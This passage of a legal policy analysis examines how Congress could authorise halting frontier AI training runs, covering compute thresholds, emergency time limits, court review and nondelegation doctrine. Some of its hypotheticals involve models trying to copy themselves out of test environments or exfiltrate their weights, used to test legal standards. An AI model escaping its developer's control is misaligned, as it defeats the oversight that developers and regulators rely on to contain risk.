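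A capability trigger for coverage would also discourage testing. If a bad test result brought a company under the law, a company would stay outside it longer by running fewer tests. A compute threshold does not have this effect, because a company knows from its own training plan whether it will pass 10^26 operations.

### Combining the two

Congress could apply the statute to developers that use more than a threshold amount of computing power. Those developers would have to report planned training runs and test the models as they train them. The Secretary could stop a run only after finding that the model had a listed ability or was likely to gain it before training ended. To support a prediction, the Secretary could use tests of saved copies of the model, or of smaller models that the developer had trained by the same method.

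The FRONTIER Act already comes close to this arrangement, since it combines a compute threshold with a finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A list of abilities would make that finding more specific. A test result can help show that a model can design a weapon, but to show that a disaster is imminent, an official must also predict how people will use the model.

The compute threshold can be fairly low if crossing it triggers only a duty to report and test, because covering too many models would then just give their developers some extra paperwork. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, crossing 10^25 during the pause would stop the training run altogether, so a mistake in the number would have much more serious consequences.

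Congress could also use data center capacity to find large runs before they start. Romney's bill defined a covered data center as one with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second, which is roughly 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. At 40% of that capacity, such a center would need about 29 days to reach 10^26 operations. A duty to report runs in these centers would give the Secretary earlier notice than counting operations once training begins, although a developer could spread a run across several smaller centers.

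A dangerous model could still fall below the threshold, especially as algorithms improve. The statute could let the Secretary name such a model individually after making the same capability finding, much as the TikTok law lets the President add another company's app. Because a small developer would have no reason to expect an order, its duties and any penalties should begin only when it receives notice. The Secretary would have to learn of the model some other way than through required reports, because a developer below the threshold would have no duty to report it.

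## Time limits, reports to Congress and sunset clauses

Once Congress has chosen a trigger, it has to decide how long a halt may last and who may extend it. The best precedent is the steel strike that began on July 15, 1959, when about half a million steelworkers walked out and closed 85% of the country's mills. President Eisenhower used the Taft-Hartley Act to obtain a temporary injunction against the strike, rather than seizing the mills as Truman had in 1952. The Supreme Court upheld the injunction, with one dissent, in *United Steelworkers of America v. United States* (1959).

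### The 80-day injunction

The procedure begins in a section of the U.S. Code headed *National emergencies; appointment of board of inquiry by President* (2023) and ends in the sections that follow *Injunctions during national emergency; adjustment efforts by parties during injunction period*. It has five steps:

1. If the President believes that a strike affecting a substantial part of an industry will "imperil the national health or safety," he may appoint a board of inquiry. The board reports the facts and each side's position but may not make recommendations. The President must publish the report.
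2. The President may then direct the Attorney General to ask a federal court for an injunction. The judge must independently find that the strike affects a substantial part of the industry and endangers national health or safety.
3. While the injunction is in force, both sides must make every effort to settle, with help from federal mediators.
4. After 60 days the board reports again. The National Labor Relations Board then has 15 days to hold a secret ballot of employees on the employer's last offer, and 5 more to certify the result.
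5. After the certification, or an earlier settlement, the Attorney General must ask the court to lift the injunction, and the court must do so. The President then sends Congress a full report, with any recommendations he wants to make.

These sections end the injunction when officials certify the ballot, and they never mention 80 days. Justices Felix Frankfurter and John Harlan treated 80 days as the maximum, which is the sum of the 60-, 15- and 5-day periods in the text. If officials certified the ballot a month late, the government could argue that the injunction was still in force. A halt statute should specify how many days an order lasts, so that a slow agency cannot prolong it.

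Eisenhower appointed the board on October 9, and the government sued on October 20, the day after the board reported. A district judge granted the injunction the next day, but an appeals court put it on hold, so it had no effect until the Supreme Court ruled on November 7. The process took 29 days, which would be too slow for a model that might escape its developer's control within a week.

The union wanted the courts to consider whether an injunction was good labor policy and whether the government had better options. The justices refused, holding that the board's public report, the President's personal responsibility, the settlement procedures and the injunction's "limited duration" reflected policy choices by Congress that bound the courts. Judges only had to decide whether the strike met the two statutory conditions. The limits therefore helped the government, because Congress had already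 decided how much interference an emergency justified.

The government still had to prove the emergency. The Court relied on evidence that the strike was delaying specific defense projects, including missiles and nuclear submarines. Justice William O. Douglas dissented because the military used less than 1% of the steel the mills shipped. He asked why the injunction should send 500,000 people back to work if 5,000 or 10,000 could make what the military needed. The majority answered that the statute did not require the government to design a partial reopening or prove one impossible.

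A developer could make Douglas's argument against an order to stop a whole training run when only one stage seemed dangerous. The 1959 ruling would help the government if the halt statute, like Taft-Hartley, did not require the mildest effective measure. But a federal judge issued the injunction in that case after finding the facts, so the ruling is weaker support for an order that a Secretary issues alone.

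Congress had also required the two sides to try to settle their dispute during the 80 days. The steel companies and the union reached a settlement in January 1960, before the period ended. A 90-day halt is easier to justify if the developer has to use it to fix a stated flaw and the government has to test the result, because otherwise the same danger may remain when the halt ends.

### Emergencies that presidents keep renewing

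The National Emergencies Act of 1976 also has time limits, but they have been much less effective. It governs declarations of emergency, including those that President Trump used for his 2025 tariffs. According to the website PolicyRisk, an emergency lapses after one year unless the President renews it. Under the U.S. Code, each chamber of Congress must meet every six months "to consider a vote" on ending the emergency, but that wording does not clearly require a vote.

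The National Emergencies Act, as published on the government's document site, govinfo, lets Congress end an emergency by enacting a joint resolution, which the President can veto. Greene (2025), in *National Emergencies Act*, counted 16 such resolutions up to February 2025, one of which became law and ended the COVID-19 emergency. In 2019 both chambers voted twice to end the emergency that Trump had declared at the Mexican border, and he vetoed the resolution both times, according to *Reforming the National Emergencies Act* by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. If every senator votes, 34 are enough to sustain a veto and keep an emergency in force.

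The 1976 Act originally gave Congress an easier way to end an emergency, by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the President. A 1983 Supreme Court ruling in an immigration case made that method unconstitutional, and Congress replaced it with the joint resolution in 1985.

### What *Chadha* forbids

In *INS v. Chadha*, the Supreme Court held that a "legislative veto" was unconstitutional. The Attorney General had used a statutory power to suspend the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa. The statute let either chamber of Congress overrule such a decision, and the House did so in December 1975.

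Article I of the Constitution requires both chambers to pass a bill and then present it to the President. In INS v. Chadha, the Supreme Court held that the House had to follow this procedure because its resolution was legislative in effect. The resolution changed the rights of someone outside Congress, since Chadha could have stayed in the country without it. Congress had put 295 similar veto provisions into 196 statutes between 1932 and 1975, but the Court held that their convenience did not make them constitutional.

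A halt statute cannot let the House end an order by disapproving it, let both chambers end it by concurrent resolution, or make a renewal depend on a committee's consent. Each of these clauses would let legislators change a developer's legal position without passing a law.

Such a clause could also leave the Secretary with more power than Congress intended. The immigration statute had a severability clause, so the Court struck out the veto and left the Attorney General's power in place. Justice William Rehnquist objected that Congress had consistently refused to grant that power without keeping ultimate control. If Congress let a Secretary halt training subject to a House veto, a court might likewise strike out the veto and leave the Secretary's power to halt training. A drafter who considers the check essential should choose one that courts will uphold.

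### Expiry unless Congress extends the order

Congress can lawfully limit by statute how long an order lasts and require a new law to extend it. Tariffs under Section 122 of the Trade Act, for example, end after 150 days unless Congress extends them. In a footnote in *Chadha*, the Supreme Court wrote that "durational limits on authorizations and formal reporting requirements" are well within Congress's power. Another footnote quotes James Madison's 1787 prediction that, because laws would be difficult to repeal, Congress would limit their duration "to require renewal instead of repeal."

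If an order expires automatically, a majority in either chamber can let it lapse by refusing to pass an extension. The President then has nothing to veto, so opponents don't need two-thirds of each chamber to end the order.

The Court also approved "report and wait" provisions, under which a measure takes effect only after Congress has had time to pass a law against it. A waiting period would defeat the purpose of a first emergency order, but it could work for a renewal. The Secretary could report the planned renewal 30 days before the current order ends, so the halt would continue while Congress considered it. However, the President could veto a law blocking the renewal, so a waiting period is a weaker check than automatic expiry.

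Reformers want national emergencies to expire automatically. POGO recommends requirements from two bills in the last Congress, the ARTICLE ONE Act and the REPUBLIC Act, which would have ended a new emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it by joint resolution. POGO would also apply the requirements to the more than 40 emergencies already in force. With each declaration or renewal, it would have the President send Congress a report explaining the circumstances, how long the emergency should last and what he plans to do. For a renewal, the report would cover his actions over the past year.

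The main argument for this reform is that a president could no longer keep an emergency in force for decades just because Congress cannot override his veto. Legislators would also have to take a public position on each emergency. Under a training halt, a developer would know that one official alone could not extend the order indefinitely.

The main argument against having orders expire unless Congress extends them is that Congress often fails to act even when most of its members agree. Suppose the Secretary stops a training run in October because the model has tried to copy itself out of its test environment, and the order expires in early January. The House passes an extension, but a few senators delay it to win a concession on the budget. A new Congress takes office, and the bill has to start again. The order lapses, and the developer may lawfully resume training although the model is just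 as dangerous. A developer that expected this might wait for the order to lapse instead of fixing the problem.

The history in *Chadha* gives some support to this worry. In 1937 the House spent five and a half hours on four bills about individual deportations and finished none of them. In 1948 Congress required both chambers to approve every suspended deportation. A year later, the House Judiciary Committee called that system unworkable. But Congress was then receiving thousands of cases a year, and it could probably handle two or three training halts more carefully.

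Congress could reduce the risk that a needed order lapses during a deadlock by guaranteeing a prompt vote on an extension and limiting debate in the Senate. It could also let the Secretary renew an order for up to a year, after which any extension would require a new law. The developer would then face a longer halt without congressional approval, but a short deadlock would not end the order.

A law extending a halt against one named company could also be challenged on the ground that Congress was judging an individual case, which is a court's job. Justice Lewis Powell would have decided *Chadha* on that ground, because the House had judged one person's case. In 1940, Attorney General Robert Jackson raised a similar concern about a bill to deport one named person, calling it a departure from "an unbroken American practice and tradition." The majority in *Chadha* did not decide whether such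 a law would be valid. Despite the TikTok ruling, a general law would be safer. For example, Congress could authorize the Secretary to continue any halt past one year if the developer's model still meets the statutory test for danger.

### The life of an order and the life of the power

An expiry date on an order protects the developer from an indefinite halt. A sunset clause can also end the power itself, so that the Secretary may not issue new orders after a certain date. Taft-Hartley limits how long each injunction lasts, but the power to seek one does not expire.

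| Bill or statute | How long an order or pause lasts | How long the power lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Taft-Hartley Act | 80 days | No end date |
| FRONTIER Act | Up to 45 days, then 90 days, with unlimited renewals on new findings | No end date in section 8 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No limit stated | Apparently open-ended, with yearly updates to its definitions |
| Sanders and Casar bill | Until the new department is fully staffed and has issued rules | The ban on superintelligence is permanent |

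Under the FRONTIER Act, a Secretary who kept making the required finding could halt a training run for years without asking Congress. The U.S. House text requires the Secretary to give Congress a copy of each order, notify four committees within 7 days after an order ends, and report at least twice a year on all orders, hearings and lawsuits. These reports would help Congress supervise the Secretary, but no committee has to act on them. Congress could also require the Secretary to recommend legislation before renewing an order for, say, the third time.

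A sunset on the power would be especially useful for AI because the definitions go out of date quickly. If the power to halt training ended after four years, Congress would have to reconsider the compute threshold when it renewed the law. But if Congress failed to renew the law in time, the government would lose the power to stop any dangerous training run, which is worse than the lapse of a single order.

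The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would make such a lapse more serious. If the clause remained after the power in section 8 expired, the clause would still keep officials from using other laws against an imminent catastrophic risk, so the two provisions should expire together. Even then, a developer could argue that Congress had deliberately let the power lapse and that a president who ordered a halt anyway was acting against its will.

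The statute also has to specify what happens to existing orders when the power expires. Under the National Emergencies Act, the end of an emergency does not affect penalties already incurred, or an "action taken or proceeding pending not finally concluded." The rule on penalties is worth copying, because otherwise a developer might violate an order in the last week and escape the fine. The quoted phrase is risky, because the government could argue that a halt order is an unfinished "action" that survives the sunset. The statute would be clearer if it ended every order when the power expires, or if it let existing orders run to their own end dates but barred officials from renewing them.

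### What time limits do in court

A government lawyer defending a 90-day halt could argue, much as the justices did in 1959, that the time limit and the reporting duty show that Congress considered the power and decided how far it should go.

But neither that ruling nor *Chadha* nor the tariff case requires a statute to have a sunset clause to be valid. The *Chadha* footnote permits Congress to set time limits but does not require them. In 1959 the time limit did not even help with the constitutional question. The union argued that the statute gave judges work that was not judicial, and the Supreme Court held only that ending the injunction after a set time did not make the work nonjudicial.

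Time limits also cannot replace a clear grant of power. The emergencies behind the 2025 tariffs were subject to yearly renewal and to votes in Congress, but courts still struck down the tariffs.

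## Court review of a halt order

A developer that considers a halt order unlawful will want a judge to lift it before it expires. Subsection (k) of the FRONTIER Act's section 8 would determine when the developer could go to court and what it could argue there. The U.S. House of Representatives text has five main rules:

- No court may review a provisional order until the Secretary of Commerce issues a final one, except on certain constitutional claims.
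- Only the federal district court in Washington may hear a challenge to an order.
- Filing a lawsuit does not suspend the order.
- The court may set aside a final order only if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law."
- If the government sues a developer for violating a final order, the developer may not argue in that case that the order is invalid.

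The first rule is the hardest to defend because a provisional order can last 45 days, and in that time the developer normally gets a hearing only before the Secretary or an officer the Secretary picks. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions that the Washington court reviews orders, but not that the developer has to wait for that review.

### Orders that take effect before a hearing

The Due Process Clause usually requires the government to offer some kind of hearing before it takes away a significant property interest, but courts make an exception for emergencies. The closest precedent is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981), in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a law that required the Secretary of the Interior to halt surface coal mining at once if an inspection found a violation that put the public in immediate danger. Congress had in mind the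 1972 collapse of a coal-waste dam near Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, which killed 124 people and left 4,000 homeless.

A district judge had blocked these orders. One company had suffered significant losses from three closures before getting them overturned, and the judge thought the law's criteria were too subjective. He also wanted the Secretary to answer requests for temporary relief within 24 hours instead of five days. The Supreme Court rejected both conclusions. It took the three reversals as a sign that the review procedure worked, but left open a different result if an agency showed "a pattern of abuse and arbitrary action." It held that when only property is at stake, due process is satisfied if "there is at some stage an opportunity for a hearing and a judicial determination."

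*Hodel* should protect the Secretary of Commerce's power to stop a training run before holding a hearing. But the mining law upheld in that case gave companies a quicker way to seek relief from a stop order than the draft AI statute does.

| | Mine closure order in *Hodel* | FRONTIER Act provisional order |
|---|---|---|
| What must come first | A federal inspection that finds a violation and an immediate danger | The Secretary's preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk |
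| Deadline for the agency's answer | 5 days for temporary relief | 30 days for a hearing decision, 14 for a request to lift the order |
| Court review if the agency refuses | Available | None until a final order, except on constitutional claims |
| When the order expires | After 30 days, unless officials hold a public hearing at or near the mine | After 45 days at most |

The mining law also defined the danger better, as a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause substantial physical harm before anyone could correct it. The Court relied on this definition when it held that the criteria were specific enough to reduce the risk of mistakes. The FRONTIER Act's standard, a "present or impending" risk, is much looser. Congress could adapt the mining definition by requiring that the harm be likely to happen before the developer could fix the flaw without halting training.

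### Whether 45 days is too long

A mistaken halt can be expensive. Suppose a developer rents 100,000 H100 chips at the August 2026 median price of $3.38 an hour. If the chips sit idle for 45 days, the developer pays about $365 million for computing it doesn't use. It could reduce the loss by using the chips to serve existing customers, but a competitor might still release a similar model first. The developer could not recover the money by winning in court later, because the Administrative Procedure Act does not allow damages.

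The developer would argue that *Hodel* approved a procedure as a whole, including a judge's review when the Secretary refused temporary relief, and that section 8 leaves out this review. It could also cite *Barry v. Barchi* (1979). New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a full hearing, but ruled for him because the law did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards, so he could have served the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he deserved it.

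Section 8 has a similar gap. The bar on review ends only when the Secretary issues a final order. A Secretary who stopped a run on weak evidence could let the provisional order lapse on day 45 without issuing a final one, and no court would hear an ordinary challenge. The developer could then argue that it had no "judicial determination" at any stage.

The government would answer that section 8 does guarantee a hearing, at which the developer sees the evidence and the Secretary has to justify the order. The Supreme Court has also accepted longer waits. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), it unanimously upheld a law under which a bank officer suspended after a criminal indictment might wait 90 days for a decision. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), it upheld wartime price controls under which a seller had to protest to the Price Administrator before going to court. The Administrator had to give a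 first response within 30 days of the protest or 90 days of issuing the regulation, whichever came later. Finally, the government would argue that wrongly lifting an order could do more harm than wrongly imposing one, because a dangerous model might escape, whereas a wrongly halted developer loses money and time.

The government would probably win if the Secretary held the hearing on time and then issued a final order that a court could review. Its case would be weaker if the halt order lapsed without a final order. *Mallen* would help it less there, because a grand jury had already found probable cause to charge the banker, and that independent decision made a mistaken suspension less likely. Under section 8, nobody outside the Commerce Department has to agree before training stops.

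Congress could borrow either safeguard, by requiring one of the bill's licensed auditors to confirm the danger within a few days or by letting the developer ask the district court for relief as soon as the Secretary refuses it. The AI Kill Switch Act would already require the Secretary of Homeland Security to answer within five days, the same period as in the mining law. Allowing a lawsuit only after the provisional order lapsed would help less, because the court might dismiss the case as moot.

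### Constitutional claims

Paragraph (7) of subsection (k) lets a developer go to court immediately with a claim that section 8, or "the structure or authority of the Secretary under this Act," is unconstitutional. This largely follows *Axon Enterprise v. FTC* (2023). The Federal Trade Commission had challenged the purchase of a competitor by Axon, a body-camera company, and Axon sued, arguing that the agency's in-house judges had unconstitutional protection from removal. The Supreme Court held that Axon could sue without first going through the agency's proceeding, because later review could not undo the harm of facing an illegitimate proceeding.

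Paragraph (7) fits a complaint about one particular order less well. If a Secretary halted a training run because the developer's chief executive had criticized the President, the developer would be claiming that the Secretary used section 8 unconstitutionally, not that section 8 itself is unconstitutional. The government could argue that this claim has to wait for a final order.

*Webster v. Doe* (1988) would help the developer. The CIA director had dismissed an employee who disclosed that he was gay, under a law that let the director dismiss anyone when he thought it advisable in the national interest. The Supreme Court held that the employee could not get ordinary review of the dismissal but could still bring constitutional claims. Congress must be clear if it wants to bar those claims, and the Court thought that barring them from every court would raise a "serious constitutional question."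 The government could reply that section 8 only postpones the claim, but that reply fails if the Secretary never issues a final order. Adding "or an order under this section" to paragraph (7) would remove the problem.

Paragraph (7) also leaves room for dispute about where a developer can sue. It begins "Nothing in this subsection," and the same subsection contains the rule that sends all challenges to Washington. A developer with a constitutional claim could therefore file it in California or Texas and argue that the Washington court's jurisdiction is not exclusive. The government would answer that paragraph (7) preserves the claim but does not let the developer choose the court. Congress should specify which reading it intends, because otherwise the parties might spend the first weeks of an emergency disputing venue.

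### Stopping a final order

Once the Secretary issues a final order, the developer can bring any legal claim against it. The district court must set a schedule within 10 days of the filing and then move as fast as possible, but it has no deadline for ruling. The final order lasts only 90 days, so whether a judge can suspend it during the lawsuit may matter more than the judgment.

Judges can normally suspend an agency's order temporarily, after weighing the public interest, if the challenger is likely to win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. Under paragraph (4), however, the court may "stay" a final order only if it "determines" that the order is unlawful. Read literally, this requires the developer to win the case before it can get temporary relief. The developer would rely on paragraph (3), which says that filing a suit does not suspend the order "unless the district court orders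 otherwise." This suggests that the judge keeps some power to suspend the order before deciding whether it is lawful.

In *Yakus* the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a ban on temporary stays. It reasoned that delay could have let wartime inflation do irreparable harm, and it noted that the law did not force anyone to sell at a loss. The government could argue that a catastrophe would be just as hard to repair, but the Court limited its holding to the circumstances of the case, and a judge in peacetime would probably choose a reading that preserves the usual power to grant stays. A better clause would let the judge suspend a halt order when the developer is likely to win and doing so would not seriously endanger the public.

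Sending every challenge to a single court is much safer. The price-control law did this too, because Congress feared delay and conflicting rulings from 85 district courts and 11 courts of appeals. The Supreme Court allowed it, as long as sellers had a reasonable opportunity to be heard.

### How closely a judge would examine the finding

Under the "arbitrary, capricious" standard, a judge checks whether the Secretary considered the important evidence and reasonably explained the conclusion, not whether stopping the run was the best choice. Courts are especially reluctant to second-guess technical predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption that permanently stored nuclear waste would have no significant effect on the environment. The Court wrote that when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of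 science," a reviewing court "must generally be at its most deferential."

A judge would not defer in the same way on what the statute means, because *Loper Bright* leaves that to the courts. Suppose a half-trained model copied its weights to an outside server in 6 of 200 tests, and the Secretary predicts that more training will make this more common. A judge would probably accept that prediction if the Secretary explained why the tests resembled real conditions. But the judge would decide independently whether a likely escape is an "imminent catastrophic risk." The Secretary would also need evidence of what the model might do after escaping, since an escape alone does not meet the bill's threshold for casualties or damage.

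The Secretary could lose some of this deference. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had studied waste storage at length and acknowledged the uncertainty, while the Secretary may have only a few weeks. If the Secretary also overruled the Under Secretary for AI Security, the department's own expert, a judge would have less reason to trust the prediction. Government lawyers could not make up for a poorly supported finding by adding reasons later, because courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time. A technical assessment that applies published methods would therefore help the government in court, even though the bill lets the Secretary skip it.

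The standard at the earlier hearing, "adequate evidence," is less clear because it is undefined. Federal contracting rules use the same term for suspending a contractor and define it as information sufficient to support a reasonable belief that a particular act or omission occurred. That standard is low and concerns past conduct, so Congress should write its own definition, one that applies to predictions.

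### Classified evidence

At the hearing, the developer must receive "all information on which the Secretary relied." Section 8 allows a classified annex in reports to Congress and national security redactions in published orders, but the hearing rule has no similar exception. If an intercepted message revealed that a foreign agency was about to steal a model's weights, the Secretary would have to show the developer the message or not rely on it. The government could ask a court to infer an exception, but the developer would point out that Congress wrote exceptions into the neighboring subsections.

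Subsection (k) does not mention classified evidence. The D.C. Circuit held in *Jifry v. FAA* (2004) that judges may examine such evidence privately even if no statute provides for it, and IEEPA expressly allows the practice. But in *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the same court ruled for a company that President Obama had ordered to sell wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. It held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence against it and to respond before losing its property.

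A halt statute could let the Secretary give classified evidence to the judge alone, as long as the developer receives an unclassified summary detailed enough to answer. A developer told only that its model is "a security risk" cannot point out, for example, that the tests used an older version. The Secretary should still try to justify the order on public evidence, as the government did in the TikTok case.

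### Challenging an order after violating it

Paragraph (5) is meant to prevent developers from continuing to train and contesting the order only when the government sues them. The defendants in *Yakus* sold beef above the legal price, never filed a protest, and argued at their criminal trial that the regulation was invalid. The Supreme Court held that Congress could keep that argument out of the trial because the law had given them another way to raise it. According to EBSCO's *Yakus v. United States*, Justice Wiley Rutledge argued in dissent that any court should be able to consider whether the laws it applies are constitutional.

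The U.S. Supreme Court has since become more cautious. *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corp* (2025) concerned a lawsuit over unwanted fax advertisements. The Federal Communications Commission had decided that the relevant law did not cover faxes received through online services, and the company that sent the faxes argued that the trial judge had to accept this reading. Six justices disagreed, holding that a law that gives one court "exclusive jurisdiction" over early challenges does not by itself stop other courts from considering an agency's legal mistakes in a later enforcement case. Congress "can and must say so" if it wants to bar that later review.

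Paragraph (5) does so for final orders, at least in civil cases. It applies to "an action under subsection (m)," which contains both civil and criminal penalties. But lawyers usually call a criminal case a prosecution rather than an action, so an executive facing ten years in prison could argue that paragraph (5) does not apply. *McLaughlin* would support that argument, because the Court held that ambiguous wording is not enough to take away review.

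Even an express bar can be unfair to people who had no reason to sue earlier, and the U.S. Supreme Court warned in a footnote that applying one to them might violate due process. The named developer would have little reason to complain, because the Secretary serves it with the order directly and it can sue as soon as the order is final. A cloud company that learned of the order later would have a better argument. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, had the opposite concern, that plutonium shippers and nuclear reactor operators would feel freer to break agency rules. Her concern is a good reason to keep paragraph (5) for developers that had a fair chance to sue first.

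Provisional orders are harder to defend. Fines for violating one could reach $450 million over 45 days, and a willful violation is a crime. Yet the developer could not bring an ordinary challenge before violating the order or, apparently, during an enforcement case. In *Yakus* the Court stressed that sellers did not have to break the law and risk severe penalties to test it. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), an immigration case, it held that the government may not rely on an administrative order to prove a crime if the defendant never had a meaningful chance at judicial review. Congress should at least let defendants contest a provisional order in a criminal trial if no court has reviewed it.

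The civil penalties raise a separate question about juries. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose a fine for securities fraud through an in-house judge, because the defendant had a right to a jury. Section 8 mostly avoids this problem, since the Attorney General must sue in federal court to collect a penalty. A jury could decide whether the developer kept training, but paragraph (5) would keep it from deciding whether a final order was justified.

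The AI Kill Switch Act is more open to challenge because the Secretary of Homeland Security could impose fines of up to $20 million a day after an administrative hearing. The government would argue that, unlike fraud, violating a shutdown order has no close equivalent in the common law, and that the Court allowed agency fines for workplace safety violations in *Atlas Roofing* (1977). The government would not need this argument if a federal court imposed the fines.

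### Why the government benefits from review

The drafters want to limit review because a judge who knows little about AI might suspend a necessary order after reading a few hurried briefs. But judges presume that Congress wants courts to be able to review agency actions, so they tend to read limits on review narrowly. A developer with no ordinary claim will also look for a constitutional one.

Suppose the Secretary halts a run because of a test result that came from another company's model. If a court could review the order, the developer could show the judge the mistake, and the judge could lift the order without questioning section 8. Under the bill as written, the developer could not raise the mistake in court until there was a final order. It would instead argue that section 8 violates due process because it leaves such mistakes uncorrected for weeks, and the mistaken halt would be strong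 evidence for that argument. If the developer won, the Secretary could lose the power to issue provisional orders against anyone.

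## Constitutional objections that clear wording does not answer

Even if a statute expressly lets the Secretary of Commerce halt a training run, a developer can still challenge it under the Constitution. Apart from due process, vagueness and the ban on bills of attainder, the developer could make four arguments: that Congress gave away legislative power, that training is protected speech, that the government must pay for the halt, or that Congress has no power over training inside one state.

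### The intelligible principle

The Supreme Court's latest major ruling on nondelegation, the doctrine under which Congress must give an official an intelligible principle to follow, is *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress never set the rate, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) recalculates every quarter. In early 2022 it was 25.2% of the companies' projected revenue. Consumers' Research, a nonprofit, argued that a law that raises money must contain a fixed rate or a cap.

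Six justices disagreed. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Congress must make the general policy and the limits of the agency's authority clear enough for courts and the public to tell whether the agency has followed the law. The statute required the FCC to raise a "sufficient" amount, which the Court read as both a minimum and a maximum, and it described whom the fund should help and which services qualified. The FCC could change those services as technology changed, as long as it kept applying the statute's criteria. A halt statute could likewise let the Secretary update the methods for judging AI risk.

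The *Harvard Law Review*'s *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) calls the nondelegation doctrine "remarkably lax." But one of the two provisions that the Supreme Court struck down under it in 1935 resembles a badly drafted power to halt AI training. The provision in *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* let the President ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state quotas, but gave him no standard for deciding when to do so.

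The FRONTIER Act's phrase "imminent catastrophic risk" gives the Secretary much more guidance. The bill's policy is to prevent disasters caused by frontier models, and its casualty and damage thresholds and list of conduct limit the Secretary's power. A developer's best reply is that the Court demands more guidance for powers that affect the whole economy. It could add that "present or impending" sets no time limit, and that the Secretary "may" act but never has to. The government would still very likely win under current law, because each order binds one developer and the Court has upheld much vaguer standards, including a power to license broadcasters in the "public interest."

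Letting the Secretary halt training "in the national interest" instead would add litigation without adding much power. Taken alone, those words would let the Secretary stop a run to save electricity or protect office jobs. To defend the statute, the government would cite *Gundy v. United States* (2019), in which the Supreme Court read a delegation in light of its context and purpose. The government would argue that in a law about AI catastrophes, the national interest means the interest in preventing them. That argument would probably save the statute, but the Secretary could then no longer halt training for those other reasons.

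A developer could still get a ruling on a 90-day order even if the order expires before the courts finish reviewing it. In a case about a telephone charge that had applied for only three months, the Court still decided the dispute three years later because the same companies would face similar charges that also ended too quickly for full review. The developer would have to show that it could reasonably expect another order.

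### If Gorsuch gained two votes

Herman Gundy was convicted of a sex offense before Congress passed a national registration law for sex offenders. The law let the Attorney General decide how to apply it to the roughly half a million offenders convicted before it passed. *Gundy v. United States* (2019), a case summary from Mitchell Hamline's law school, explains that four justices found enough guidance for the Attorney General in the law's text and purpose. Justice Samuel Alito agreed only with the result. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas.

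Reason quotes Alito's comment that if a majority wanted to reconsider the doctrine, "I would support that effort." Justice Brett Kavanaugh had not taken part, but when the Supreme Court declined to hear a similar case later that year, he wrote that Gorsuch's analysis "may warrant further consideration." Five justices had now shown some interest in a stricter rule. But in 2025 Roberts and Kavanaugh joined Kagan's opinion, as did Justice Amy Coney Barrett, and only Thomas and Alito joined Gorsuch's dissent.

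Under the test Gorsuch proposed in *Gundy*, Congress must make the policy decisions itself. It may then let the executive fill in details, make a rule depend on facts that the executive finds, or assign the executive tasks that overlap with the executive's own constitutional powers. To support the fact-finding category, he relied on an 1813 case about a trade ban that would take effect depending on what the President found about British and French conduct at sea.

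A halt under the FRONTIER Act partly fits that pattern. Congress describes the danger, and the Secretary determines whether it exists. But the Secretary has to predict a disaster rather than find a present fact, and may then decline to act or choose among many restrictions. Gorsuch could well call those choices policy. Congress could partly answer that objection by writing that the Secretary "shall" suspend the training after making the finding, and by listing the few circumstances in which a milder order is enough. The Secretary would then have less flexibility, and might have to stop a developer that was already fixing the flaw. The phrase "in the national interest" would almost certainly fail Gorsuch's test.

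A broad statute could be in trouble even under the existing "intelligible principle" test. Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, reports that Kavanaugh's concurrence and Gorsuch's dissent in 2025 both emphasize that larger powers need tighter limits. Howe and Shemtob (2025) report in *Justices pass on opportunity to further limit the power of federal agencies* that Gorsuch also wants courts to consider "other guides" beyond that test. *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine*, an article from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that nothing in the Court's precedents prevents it from striking down a law in future.

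The choice of official matters to Justice Kavanaugh. *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers' Research*, from Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group that filed a brief on the losing side, notes that he is more concerned about broad delegations to independent agencies, whose heads the President cannot freely remove. Giving the halt power to the Secretary of Commerce, who answers to the President, would avoid that concern, but giving it to a new independent AI commission would not.

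The 2025 ruling also limits the role of private auditors. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set rules for the rest, but four years later it upheld a version in which producers only made proposals to an agency. In the 2025 case, the FCC could use a private company's calculations because the FCC kept the final decision. The FRONTIER Act is safe on this point because an auditor refers a danger to the Secretary, who decides what to do. A clause that stopped training automatically whenever an auditor reported an imminent risk would be much harder to defend.

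### Whether training is speech

The developer's free speech argument starts with cases about source code, the form of a program that people write and read. Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get a government license before publishing his encryption program online. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him two to one, holding that his source code was expression and that officials had too much discretion to block it. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding precedent. But in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

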